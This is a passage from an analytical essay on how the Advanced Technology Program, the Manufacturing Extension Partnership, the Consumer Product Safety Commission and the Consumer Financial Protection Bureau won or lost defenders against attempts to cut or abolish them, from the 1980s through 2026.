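The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 believed that the Advanced Technology Program (ATP) paid for research that companies should and would do themselves, according to the American Institute of Physics's *GAO Report Inconclusive on Impacts of Advanced Technology Program* (1996). Congress cut the program by about a third for 1996. From 2000 the House repeatedly passed budgets with no money for ATP, but the final law funded it each time. By 2006 its funding had fallen to $79 million, less than a quarter of its peak. In 2007 Congress replaced it with a smaller program that excluded large companies, and in 2012 it stopped funding the replacement.

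ATP doesn't fit a simple reading of Wilson well, because its benefits went to identifiable companies. By the end of 2007 it had paid out about $2.4 billion for 824 projects. But a single company could receive money for at most three years and a joint venture for five, so most recipients had little to lose by the next budget. Half of the winners in one survey by Congress's audit office said they would have gone ahead with their projects without the grant.

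MEP began with three centers in 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (2021) reports that it had seven by 1992, 44 in 1994 and 70 by 1996, with at least one in every state. States, universities and other nonprofit organisations run the centers and raise part of the money themselves.

The original law cut off federal funding to each center after six years, so the earliest centers would have reached the limit in about 1995. Congress removed the limit in 1998, and NIST's *Sun Sets on Manufacturing Centers' Sixth-Year Funding Restriction* announced the change when President Clinton signed it into law. The limit may well have helped to organise the centers, because each had to persuade Congress by a set date or lose its federal money.

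In 2004 Congress cut funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership from $105.9 million to $38.6 million, then restored all of it the next year. George W. Bush proposed ending the program's federal funding in his last budget, and the first Trump administration proposed the same four years in a row, but Congress kept funding it each time.

| | Advanced Technology Program | Manufacturing Extension Partnership |
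|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Companies, including large ones | Centers run by states, universities and nonprofits |
| Length of support | Up to 3 years for one company, 5 for a joint venture | No limit since 1998 |
| Main objection | The government was picking winners | Taxpayers were paying for advice that firms could buy |
| Deepest early cut | 1996, never reversed | 2004, reversed in 2005 |
| Outcome | Replaced in 2007, and the successor lost its funding in 2012 | Still operating in 2026 |

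### The partnership under attack in 2025 and 2026

On 1 April 2025 the second Trump administration withheld money from ten of the 51 centers, including those in Kansas, Iowa and Wyoming, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing* (2025). Eight days later House members urged continued support for MEP in a letter published by Representative Goodlander's office (2025). The letter is weak evidence of a quick response, because members send such requests every year during the budget process. The administration's retreat that spring after objections from both parties, reported in the trade magazine Food Processing's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Next Year*, is better evidence.

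The retreat didn't last. On 10 October NIST's acting director wrote that the agency had decided to end the program because it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities" (IndustryWeek, *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*). Congress's 2026 funding law gave MEP $175 million and barred the department from reducing the number of centers. The department then delayed contracts and attached new conditions to them, according to a bill summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026). In April 2026, IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* reported that nine state centers were waiting for overdue contracts and that the president's 2027 budget again proposed eliminating the program.

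Two Democratic senators asked Congress's auditors in June to investigate. In their letter (Senator Peters's office, 2026), they wrote that 90% of centers had frozen hiring or laid off staff. That figure came from a briefing by the American Small Manufacturers Coalition, which had campaigned against the shutdown, so it may be too high. The department pointed to inspector general reports that the program had overstated its economic impact. The senators replied that the inspector general had told their staff this was no legal ground for withholding the money.

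Funding had begun to resume by autumn. In July NIST opened a competition to run centers in 13 states and Puerto Rico, and its new director praised the program. In September it awarded more than $30 million to centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico (NIST, 2026). *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored* (Putre, 2026) reported that Ohio's center regained its funding with a new operator, the state's manufacturers' association.

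Even after 38 years, MEP's defenders could keep the program in law and win it more money than it had received under the first Trump administration, but they couldn't make the department pay on time. A bipartisan Senate bill would address this by requiring the department to run the program and by setting deadlines for replacing a center's operator.

### What geography explains

The centers' locations help explain who defended them. Two of the four senators leading the bill are Republicans from Ohio, which was waiting for a new center. Sharice Davids, who sponsored the House version, represents Kansas, one of the states that lost funding in April 2025. When Kansas received $2.2 million a year later, her office presented the money as her achievement in *Davids Delivers New Grant for Kansas Manufacturing* (2026). A legislator can claim credit much more easily for a local center than for a research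 grant to a company that may finish its work in another state.

As Model Cities showed, a program that spreads money across many places also has to give each place enough to keep an organisation going. MEP's 2020 budget was $146 million, or about $2.9 million per center before subtracting NIST's own costs. ATP's average project received about the same amount, but only once. The MEP centers employed more than 1,400 field staff, who had a reason to call their representatives every year.

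The centers were probably better defenders of MEP than the firms they advised, because a center might have to close without the program. In surveys cited by the Congressional Budget Office, about half of MEP's client firms said they could get the same services elsewhere, though at a higher price.

MEP survived its first serious attack at about seven years old, won its first clear vote of confidence at ten, and had a deep cut reversed for the first time at about sixteen. A new body starting from nothing would probably take longer. MEP jumped to 44 centers in 1994 because NIST took over centers that a Defense Department project had funded, and many centers had existed before MEP did. They brought staff and local allies with them.

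Comparing ATP and MEP doesn't show how much geography contributed to their different outcomes, because the programs differed in other ways. ATP was more expensive in the mid-1990s, gave money to large companies and offended Republicans who objected to the government choosing between firms. MEP had state governments as partners and could fund its recipients indefinitely. Any of these differences might have saved MEP even if it had operated in fewer states.

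A regulator or testing laboratory usually has one headquarters and no local partners that share its costs. If a program with centers in every state needed about ten years to win a clear vote of confidence, an agency without such centers is unlikely to win one sooner unless a union, a compliance industry or firms afraid of state rules defend it early.

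## The Consumer Product Safety Commission: survival with reduced powers

In May 1981, eight years after the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened, the Reagan administration asked Congress to abolish it. The commission had no state-run centers to defend it, but it survived with less money and weaker powers. If survival shows that an agency has a constituency, the commission gained one fairly quickly for a safety regulator. However, its defenders were only one of several reasons it survived.

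### Early friends and enemies

Congress created the commission in October 1972, and it began work the following May. Its job is to protect people from unreasonable risks of injury by consumer products such as cribs and lawnmowers. The law doesn't define an unreasonable risk, but according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Congress meant the agency to weigh a product's performance and availability against how often and how badly it hurts people. The commission could set mandatory standards, ban products and order recalls. It also took over older laws on flammable fabrics and child-resistant packaging from other agencies.

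Congress also gave the commission some legal protection. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* quotes the 1972 rules, which provide for five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and let a president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1976 Congress also barred the White House from approving the commission's appointments, according to files in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Improvements Act of 1976* (1976).

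These legislators and the consumer groups that had campaigned for the 1972 law were the commission's main supporters in its first years, but they were also the coalition that had created it.

The commission's enemies were mostly firms, as Wilson's typology would predict. One of the worst disputes was over Tris, a flame retardant that clothing makers had used on children's sleepwear to meet a federal flammability standard. In 1977 the commission banned clothes treated with Tris because tests had linked the chemical to cancer, and manufacturers had to absorb the losses.

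The commission also gave its supporters few achievements to cite. Congress's audit office reported in 1977 that in more than four years the commission had issued only three mandatory standards under its main law, for swimming pool slides, matchbooks and safety glass.

### The attempt to abolish it in 1981

Reagan's first budget proposed $33 million for the commission in 1982, a quarter less than the $44 million for 1981. The White House budget office put the cut at 30%, and The Christian Science Monitor's *End buyer safety panel, a former chairman says* (1981) put it at a third, possibly because they were comparing the proposal with what President Carter had planned to spend.

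The commission was also due for reauthorisation, so Congress had to review its powers anyway. In April a Senate subcommittee chaired by Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican, held hearings. James C. Miller III, who ran Reagan's task force on cutting regulation, testified but never suggested abolishing the commission.

On 8 May 1981, David Stockman, the budget director, wrote to Senator Kasten: "Our preference would be to abolish the agency entirely." He argued that the commission's future benefits probably wouldn't exceed its costs, and that other agencies could do much of its work better. If Congress wouldn't close it, he wanted it moved into the Commerce Department under a single administrator, without its authority over products that damage health slowly. The Washington Post's *Reagan Wants to Ax Product Safety Agency* (1981), which reported the letter, described it as a late attempt to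 change senators' minds.

The Senate Commerce Committee voted by a one-vote margin to keep the commission going for two more years on a smaller budget, according to the *Christian Science Monitor* editorial "Saving a safety agency." A House subcommittee had already backed a three-year extension.

Congress settled the matter in Reagan's large budget bill, which also cut food stamps and many other programs. The House passed its version by 232 to 193 on 26 June, according to Voteview. The final act, which Reagan signed in August, authorised the commission for two more years and limited its powers.

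By then Reagan had found a chairman he liked, which gave his administration less reason to close the agency. He nominated Nancy Harvey Steorts on 9 July, two months after Stockman's letter, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. CPSC's *Nancy Harvey Steorts Confirmed By Senate As New Chairman* (1981) reports that she promised to concentrate on a few priorities and to work with industry on voluntary programs.

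### Who defended it

Consumer groups did the most visible lobbying, though they started late. In the week before Stockman sent his letter, the National Consumers League wrote to senators asking them to preserve the commission's funding and independence. The league and the Consumer Federation of America also disputed his claim that the commission had already done most of its work. Both groups were older than the commission; the league dates from 1899.

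The Christian Science Monitor's editorial called closing the commission unwise and supported the two-year extension. Writing an editorial, like expressing approval in an opinion poll, takes little effort, and nothing suggests this one changed a vote.

Wendell Ford, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that abolishing the commission would take the country back to a time when the government accepted no responsibility for dangerous products. Republicans held a majority on that committee, so unless several were absent, at least one of them must have voted to keep the commission. Stuart Statler, the acting chairman and also a Republican, argued hard against both abolishing the commission and moving it to the Commerce Department, but he was part of the agency's leadership rather than its constituency. The commission's first chairman, Richard Simpson, thought it had done its job and should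 close.

The Washington Post reported that few of the business groups at the April hearings favoured abolishing the commission, although all of them wanted its powers cut sharply. Industry protests also helped to defeat a plan to merge it with the Federal Trade Commission. Manufacturers may have preferred a small, weak regulator to the FTC, which had recently fought with many industries.

The Monitor's editorial, by contrast, said that many industry groups wanted the commission disbanded. The Post's account is better evidence because it describes what particular groups told Congress, but a trade association might well be more moderate at a public hearing than in private.

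Neither newspaper mentions manufacturers who wanted to keep the commission because they feared fifty sets of state rules. That fear seems to have come later, as a result of the changes industry won in 1981. A mandatory federal standard overrides different state standards for the same risk, but a voluntary one doesn't. Tablo's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a history of the agency, describes how states became more active as the federal government withdrew, and how many firms that had supported the 1981 changes then went back to Congress for relief. If Congress had abolished the commission, those firms would have lost the possibility of a national rule.

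### How hard abolition would have been

These defenders may have had little effect on the commission's survival. Democrats held the House by about 50 seats, and a House subcommittee had already voted for a three-year extension. Even if one senator on the Commerce Committee had switched sides, the House would still have had to agree to abolish the commission.

The commission would also have survived if Congress had failed to agree, so its defenders only had to prevent a majority from forming to close it. Its two-year authorisation ran out in 1983, and Congress didn't pass another until 1990. For those seven years the commission stayed open under its 1972 law, with money from the annual spending bills.

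But abolition was easier in 1981 than in most years. Senators can't filibuster a budget reconciliation bill, and enough House Democrats voted with the Republicans to pass one full of cuts they would once have opposed. The bill might also have abolished the commission, a $44 million agency, if the White House had made that a priority. Stockman waited until days before the committee vote, and he told Kasten that the administration was "not firm" even on his fallback plan.

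The attack doesn't fit the party explanation of closures very well either. Nixon, a Republican, had signed the 1972 act, so by Carpenter and Lewis's measure, Reagan came from the same party as the president at the agency's creation. The danger came from a new kind of Republican administration, and a variable for party doesn't distinguish between Republican administrations.

The commission would probably have survived without its defenders. The one-vote margin is the best evidence that they mattered, since almost anything could have tipped a vote that close, including a letter from a consumer group, but the vote was in one committee of one chamber. The changes Congress made to the commission's powers are a better measure of the defenders' strength.

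### What the commission lost

The 1981 law made a mandatory safety rule much harder to issue:

- The commission had to rely on a voluntary industry standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and most firms were likely to follow it.
- For a mandatory rule, it had to find that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would do.
- A panel of outside scientists had to review the evidence before the commission could start a rule on cancer, birth defects or genetic mutations.
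- It faced tighter limits on publishing what companies had told it about their own products.
- It lost its authority over rides at permanent amusement parks.

Stockman failed to abolish the commission or move it into the Commerce Department, but he got most of the other changes he wanted. Congress kept the commission's authority over slow-acting hazards, which he had wanted to remove, but made it difficult to use. Consumer groups saved the agency's independence but not its funding, though they had asked for both.

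The commission issued mandatory rules less often after 1981, though the earlier rate was already low. Its three early standards amounted to about two every three years. Robert Adler, a commissioner from 2009 to 2021, later estimated that it had issued about one every three years under the 1981 procedures. The rate fell even though the 1981 law had removed one cause of the earlier delays, a requirement to invite outsiders to draft each standard. The decline in mandatory rules overstates the loss, however, because some of the voluntary standards that replaced them also made products safer.

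Staff numbers are simpler to compare.

| Year | Staff | Budget | Budget in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 978 (1980) | $44 million (1981) | About $156 million |
| 2007 | About 400 | $63 million | About $97 million |
| 2025 | 534 | $151 million | $151 million |
| 2027, as requested | 459 | $135 million | Not available |

The commission lost almost three-fifths of its staff between 1980 and 2007. Reagan's first budget caused only part of the loss, and the rest came gradually under presidents and Congresses of both parties. No single year's cut was dramatic enough to rally defenders the way an attempt at abolition does.

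### The fight over 568 staff

In January 1986 the House took up a bill from Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. It would have set a minimum staff of 568 for the commission, provided $10.3 million more over three years than President Reagan wanted, and restored the commission's authority over fixed amusement rides. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1986) opposed all three provisions.

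At 13 years old, the commission had allies willing to write a minimum staff level into law, but the minimum they proposed was 42% below the 1980 level. They were trying to prevent further losses, and they failed because the bill never became law.

Congress was more willing to defend particular protections than to defend the agency itself. According to Tablo's history, Congress pushed the commission into a ban on lawn darts and a mandatory standard for garage door openers, and ordered a study of cigarettes less likely to start fires. A legislator could explain each of these to voters by pointing to children who had died, but could not do the same for a minimum staffing level.

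### The toy recalls and the 2008 act

In the summer of 2007, Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys made in China, many because of lead paint. Reporters discovered how much the commission had shrunk, and its staffing became a national story.

On 8 August 2007, between two of Mattel's largest recalls, representatives of the Consumer Federation of America and Consumers Union met Commissioner Moore's staff to discuss his proposals for new legislation, according to CPSC's *Meeting on Commissioner Moore's legislative proposals* (2007). But that autumn the commission's acting chairman, Nancy Nord, urged Congress to reject a Senate bill that would have given the agency more money and power.

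Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by 424 to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate, and George W. Bush signed it in August 2008. It limited lead and certain plastic softeners in children's products, required independent laboratories to test those products, and set up a public database of complaints. It also authorised larger budgets for several years. California and Washington had recently passed their own limits on chemicals in toys, which gave manufacturers a reason to want a national standard.

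This was the first time Congress had reversed a large part of the damage of 1981, nearly 36 years after it created the agency, and the reversal was incomplete. The act required the commission to employ at least 500 people by 2013, fewer than Waxman's 1986 bill would have required. It let the commission write rules for cribs, strollers and other infant products without making the findings required since 1981, and ordered it to issue two of these rules every six months. Rules for most other products still had to go through the slow procedure.

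The scandal clearly determined when the law passed. The same groups had supported the commission throughout the years when it was shrinking, but without the recalls they would have had little chance of getting a law like this passed. They mattered because they had proposals ready when Congress wanted some.

The new law also drew opposition from small toy makers and sellers of second-hand goods, who complained about the cost of testing. After Republicans won the House, a subcommittee held a hearing on the agency in February 2011. Public Citizen's *Attempts to Defund, Deregulate Consumer Product Safety Commission Ignore Past Tragedies* (2011) described the hearing as an effort to undo the 2008 protections and slash the agency's funding. Congress relaxed some of the testing rules that summer but left most of the act in place.

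### The plan to fold it into the health department

In April 2025 a leaked document showed that the second Trump administration planned to end the commission and give its work to a new division of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Consumer Federation of America condemned the plan at once in *Leaked Trump Administration Document Exposes Plans* (2025). By May nearly 160 groups and individual advocates had signed a letter against the plan, and Consumer Reports noted that 21 senators and 30 House members had also sent objections.

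This defence was much broader and faster than that of 1981. A year later, in May 2026, 139 groups and advocates wrote to Congress, and the National Consumers League (2026) attached their letter to its own. More than 30 of the signatories were cycling organisations, and more than a dozen were branches of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main association of children's doctors. A local cycling club can sign a joint letter in a few minutes, so the letter took less effort than the number of signatories suggests. Bicycle dealers and swimming schools signed, but no association of toy or appliance makers did.

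Trista Hamsmith's daughter Reese died in December 2020, aged 18 months, after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Hamsmith then campaigned for safety rules, as CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* describes, and her organisation, Reese's Purpose, signed the 2026 letter. Parents like her partly solve the problem of diffuse benefits because they know exactly how the lack of a safety rule harmed them. They organise in response to a death, however old the agency is.

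The defenders could do little for the commissioners. On 8 May 2025 the White House dismissed two of the three Democrats, Richard Trumka and Mary Boyle, by email, and the commission stopped the third, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, from doing his job. The emails gave no cause, although the 1972 law requires one. A federal judge reinstated all three in June, and an appeals court refused to block the order, a decision that the National Consumers League applauded. On 22 July one hundred groups and advocates wrote to Trump on the commissioners' behalf. The next day the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued.

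The commission's budget requests changed with its leadership. It first asked Congress to end its status as an independent agency in 2026, then withdrew that request and submitted a new one on 26 June 2025, according to the National Consumers League's *121 Stakeholders Call on Congress to Protect the Independence and Integrity of the CPSC*. The three Democrats were back at work that month and formed a majority, which probably explains the change better than any stakeholder letter does. After they were gone, the 2027 request again proposed moving the commission to the health department, with 14% fewer staff than in 2025.

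That move needs an act of Congress, and by late 2026 Congress hadn't passed one. Meanwhile, the administration was filling the posts it proposed to eliminate. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) reports that two new commissioners joined the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, in August and September, which filled three of the five seats and restored the quorum. In June CPSC (2026) had announced it would move its headquarters from Maryland to Washington. The government seemed to have settled for running the agency, as it had with Steorts in 1981.

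The commission's funding for 2027 was still undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the bill that covers it until 16 November, more than six weeks into the financial year.

The commission began losing capacity before any action by Congress. In June 2025 employees told The American Prospect (2025) that the office that helps small manufacturers make safe products could no longer function properly. That August the commission withdrew four proposed rules. One of them, on table saws, would have prevented or reduced an estimated 49,000 injuries a year. Another, on off-highway vehicles, had been pending since 2014. The procedures Congress imposed in 1981, when the agency was eight years old, were one reason such rules took so long. Because an unfinished rule is much easier to drop than one in force, those procedures made the agency easier to weaken in 2025.

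Feldman disagrees that the commission is in decline. He claims record enforcement, and according to an October 2026 CPSC press release, the inspector general credited him with better management. Former staff interviewed for Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* fear that the commission is weaker than ever. Both sides have an interest in their version, and both could be partly right, because an agency can bring more enforcement cases while writing fewer rules.

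The commission has also begun to lose longtime supporters. In September 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers told the commission to stop demanding emergency-room records that identify patients. For decades it had tracked injuries using records without patients' names. Legislators who want a strong product safety agency may be slower to defend its budget if they distrust how it spends the money.

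### Dating the commission's defenders

The commission took at most eight years to gain people who would defend its existence. It may have had them almost immediately, since the groups that lobbied in 1981 already existed in 1972 and had wanted the agency from the start. The defenders who are clearly new, such as Reese's Purpose, came decades later.

The commission did not have defenders able to restore its lost capacity until 2008, and they needed a scandal to do it. By that standard, it was exposed for about 27 years after surviving its first serious attack, far longer than the decade in the common argument about AI bodies. For most of that time, it was legally secure but shrinking.

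## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: legal protection against organised support

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal agency for loans and credit cards, modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. She argued that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but a family could easily get a mortgage with the same chance of putting them out of their home. Congress created the agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and it opened a year later.

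Congress gave the bureau much stronger legal protection than the commission had. Opponents have attacked the bureau ever since, so its history helps to separate what the law protected from what organised defenders protected.

### A design for surviving hostile governments

Dodd-Frank put the bureau under a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president who disliked the bureau would have to wait for the director's term to end.

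The bureau also doesn't depend on Congress for an annual budget. Its director requests money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap that Dodd-Frank set at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. This arrangement kept Congress from shrinking the bureau through annual spending bills, which had helped to shrink the product safety commission for a quarter of a century.

The act also gives the bureau duties that its leaders can't lawfully drop. It must supervise banks with more than $10 billion in assets, respond to consumers' complaints, and run offices for service members and older people. Seven agencies previously shared many of the bureau's powers, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. Abolishing the bureau would therefore force Congress to decide who should have those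 powers next.

But much depended on who was director. The bureau shares an inspector general with the Federal Reserve, and Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) reviews the recent cuts. It points out that the director decides how much to spend below the cap and how many people to employ, and that the act sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. A director could therefore greatly reduce the bureau's staff and activity without asking Congress.

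Outside Congress, the law's supporters had organised through Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer, labour and civil rights groups formed in 2009. These groups were part of the coalition that created the bureau.

### The fight over the first director

The first attack came in May 2011, before the bureau opened, when 44 Republican senators, enough to sustain a filibuster, announced that they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. They exploited a gap in the bureau's legal protection, because without a director it could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other firms that aren't banks.

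President Obama nominated Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, to lead the bureau. Consumer groups campaigned for him, and 37 state attorneys general from both parties endorsed him, though they were supporting a former colleague as well as the agency. In December 2011 a Senate motion to advance his nomination got 53 votes to 45, seven short of the 60 needed. Obama then appointed Cordray without the Senate's consent, though it was doubtful that he could legally do so. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013, by 66 to 34, after Democrats threatened to end the filibuster for such nominations.

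The bureau was three years old by then, and its structure was intact. Its defenders had helped keep the Democrats' existing Senate majority together, but a threat to change the Senate's rules ended the blockade.

### The arbitration rule and the change of leadership

In 2017 the bureau faced a full party reversal for the first time, which Carpenter and Lewis associate with an especially high risk of abolition. In June the House passed a bill to take away much of the bureau's power and let the president fire its director at will. The bill needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate, which never took it up.

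A single rule was easier to overturn, because Congress can cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in each house. In July 2017 the bureau barred financial firms from using arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class-action lawsuits. Consumer groups, trial lawyers and the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, defended the rule. A data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax helped their case. In September the company admitted that hackers had taken data on more than 140 million Americans, and people who signed up for the monitoring it offered found an arbitration clause in the terms.

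Two Republican senators sided with the rule's defenders, and the Senate tied 50–50. Vice President Pence then cast the deciding vote to overturn the rule. Seven years after its creation, the bureau had allies who could nearly save an important regulation during a national scandal about the industry it regulated.

Cordray resigned that November. He made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director so that she would take over, but President Trump named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, as acting head. English sued, and consumer groups and Democrats in Congress filed briefs supporting her. A judge refused to remove Mulvaney, and English dropped the case the following summer.

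The funding arrangement did little to protect the bureau from its own head, Mulvaney. In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter and ran the bureau from its reserve. That June he dismissed all 25 members of its consumer advisory board. The bureau became more active again after President Biden took office in 2021 and appointed a new director, so its recovery depended more on an election than on its defenders.

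### Two cases at the Supreme Court

Seila Law, a California law firm that the bureau was investigating, argued that the Constitution did not allow Congress to protect a lone director from dismissal. Trump's Justice Department agreed, and so did the bureau's director, Kathy Kraninger. Because no party defended the protection, the Supreme Court appointed a private lawyer to do so, and the Democratic House sent its own lawyer.

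In June 2020 the Court struck down the protection by 5 to 4 and decided by 7 to 2 that the rest of the bureau could stay. The ruling made it much easier for a new president to take control of the bureau. Biden was able to replace Kraninger on his first day, and Trump removed Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, within two weeks of returning to office in 2025.

In the other case, a payday lenders' association argued that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional because Congress did not vote on it every year, and in 2022 a federal appeals court agreed. If the Supreme Court had upheld that decision, firms could have challenged any rule the bureau had ever issued.

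In 2023, the Mortgage Bankers Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the National Association of Realtors filed a brief with the Supreme Court that took no position on whether the bureau's funding was lawful. The three trade groups asked the justices not to void the bureau's rules even if they ruled against it. They warned that without the rules, lenders would no longer know how to make a mortgage legally, which could throw the housing market into chaos.

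These groups had become defenders by the investment route that Patashnik describes. Lenders had rewritten their forms, bought software and trained staff to follow the bureau's mortgage rules, some of which protect compliant lenders from lawsuits. Most of those rules took effect in 2014, so the industry came to depend on them within nine years. It may have happened much sooner, since lenders had little reason to speak up until a court threatened the rules.

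The three groups were defending the rules, however, and a decision that crippled the bureau but kept its mortgage rules could have satisfied them. Their position fits Patashnik and Zelizer's 2013 observation that the finance industry seemed to want a weaker version of Dodd-Frank. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include many lenders, argued against the bureau's funding in the same case.

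In May 2024 the Court upheld the funding 7 to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas based the majority opinion on the text of the Constitution and on how early Congresses funded the government, not on what might happen to mortgages. The trade groups' warning may have made some justices more cautious, but there is no good way to tell.

### The attempt to dismantle the bureau in 2025

On 7 February 2025, when the bureau was 14 years old, Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, its acting head. The next day Vought told staff to stop supervising and investigating firms, and on 10 February he told them to stop work altogether. The bureau dismissed 182 probationary and temporary employees that week and began preparing to lay off most of its remaining staff.

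The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the bureau's staff, sued on 9 February. Its fellow plaintiffs included the National Consumer Law Center, the civil rights organisation NAACP, a legal aid group in Virginia and an association of the bureau's employees. On 14 February, the day by which one of Vought's advisers had wanted layoff notices sent, a judge temporarily barred them in an order both sides had agreed to. If the union had sued a week later, it might have had to ask the court to reinstate staff who had already been laid off.

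Judge Amy Berman Jackson then issued an injunction on 28 March that required the bureau to reinstate the employees it had dismissed and stopped it from laying anyone off. On 11 April, an appeals court loosened the injunction to allow layoffs if the bureau first made a "particularized assessment" that it could carry out its legal duties without those employees.

Six days later, Vought sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of the bureau's 1,623 employees. Three of the bureau's lawyers had made the assessment. The layoffs would have left 207 people, including 50 of the 453 who supervised financial firms and 50 of the 243 who enforced the law. Judge Jackson suspended the notices the next day, and on 28 April the appeals court restored the ban on layoffs.

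The bureau's defenders did worse in Congress that year. In the spring Republicans cancelled a rule that limited overdraft fees at large banks, using the same procedure they had used against the arbitration rule. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee then proposed cutting the cap on the bureau's funding to zero in Trump's main budget bill. Democrats objected, and the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the proposal broke the rules for budget bills. The final law, which Trump signed on 4 July, cut the cap by 46%, from 12% to 6.5%.

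In August a panel of the appeals court voted two to one to throw out Judge Jackson's injunction. It held that the union had to take complaints about lost jobs to the bodies that handle federal employment disputes, and that the other plaintiffs had not challenged a specific decision that a court could review. But the panel delayed the effect of its ruling so that the plaintiffs could ask the full court to hear the case. The full court agreed to do so on 17 December and restored the injunction while it considered the case.

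While that request was pending, Vought took what the law firm Covington's briefing *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) describes as a different path to the same end. In November the bureau told Judge Jackson that the Federal Reserve, which had been running at a loss, had no earnings from which it could lawfully fund the bureau. She rejected the argument at the end of December, and Vought asked the Fed for more money in January.

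### A smaller plan and a new nominee

The full appeals court heard arguments on 24 February 2026. A month later the administration changed its plan. In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026), the bureau's deputy director recommended keeping 556 employees and laying off 618 if the courts lifted the injunction. In a motion on 31 March, the bureau told the appeals court that this plan replaced all earlier ones and that its leaders did not intend to close the agency themselves (CFPB, 2026). The bureau also argued that the lower funding cap would make some layoffs unavoidable by late 2026.

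News reports give different sizes for this cut because they measure it from different staffing levels. The ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the bankers' trade association, described it as about half of the current staff, which is right for a workforce of 1,174. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, put it at nearly two-thirds, which is roughly the total reduction from the 1,750 people the bureau employed before Trump returned.

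On 19 June the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Jackson to reconsider the injunction in light of the new plan. It refused to let the layoffs begin or to impose the 45-day deadline the government wanted for her decision, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

By then Trump had nominated Brian Johnson to run the bureau. Johnson was a Capital One executive who had been its deputy director under Kraninger. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called him the "next hatchet man" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Trump Nomination of Brian Johnson to be CFPB Director*, 2026). The union, however, joined the government in July in asking Judge Jackson to pause the dispute over layoffs until Johnson could review the plan, and she agreed.

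The pause also ends if the Senate hasn't confirmed a director by 3 January 2027. If it confirms Johnson, he will have 60 days to decide, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026) and Banking Dive, though the inspector general's review gives the period as two days. Funding had also become less urgent. Vought had expected the bureau to run out of money in the last quarter of 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026) reports that keeping the injunction would not endanger the bureau's funding while the Senate considered Johnson.

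Vought defended the downsizing to both houses in mid-July, saying he had taken over a "weaponized" agency (Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform*, 2026). Johnson was more careful at his own hearing on 23 July. Asked about eliminating the bureau, he called it "a creature of statute" and said he meant to execute the law (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB*, 2026). He also said he had an open mind about how many staff it needed (Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

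On 17 September the committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reported that it was unclear when the full Senate would vote.

### What the bureau lost

The courts blocked the layoffs, but they had less power to keep employees from leaving. The bureau's staff still fell by a third, from 1,750 in January 2025 to 1,174 in January 2026, almost entirely because 575 employees left voluntarily or reached the end of their contracts. In May 2026 the bureau announced that it would move all its staff to its Washington headquarters. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB's Return-to-Office Plan Sets Stage for Resignation Wave* predicted that many would quit as a result.

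Five Democrats in Congress, including Warren, asked GAO to measure the effect of all this. The bureau, citing the lawsuit, declined to meet GAO's auditors or give them data, so GAO's January 2026 report relies largely on public records. According to the report, by August 2025 the bureau had told staff to stop work, closed examinations, and ended contracts and enforcement cases. GAO published its second *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* report, on changes to the bureau's priorities and workforce, on 1 December 2026.

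The inspector general's office had better access to data, though the bureau's leaders refused to be interviewed for its review too.

| Activity | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,750 in early 2025 | 1,174 in spring 2026 |
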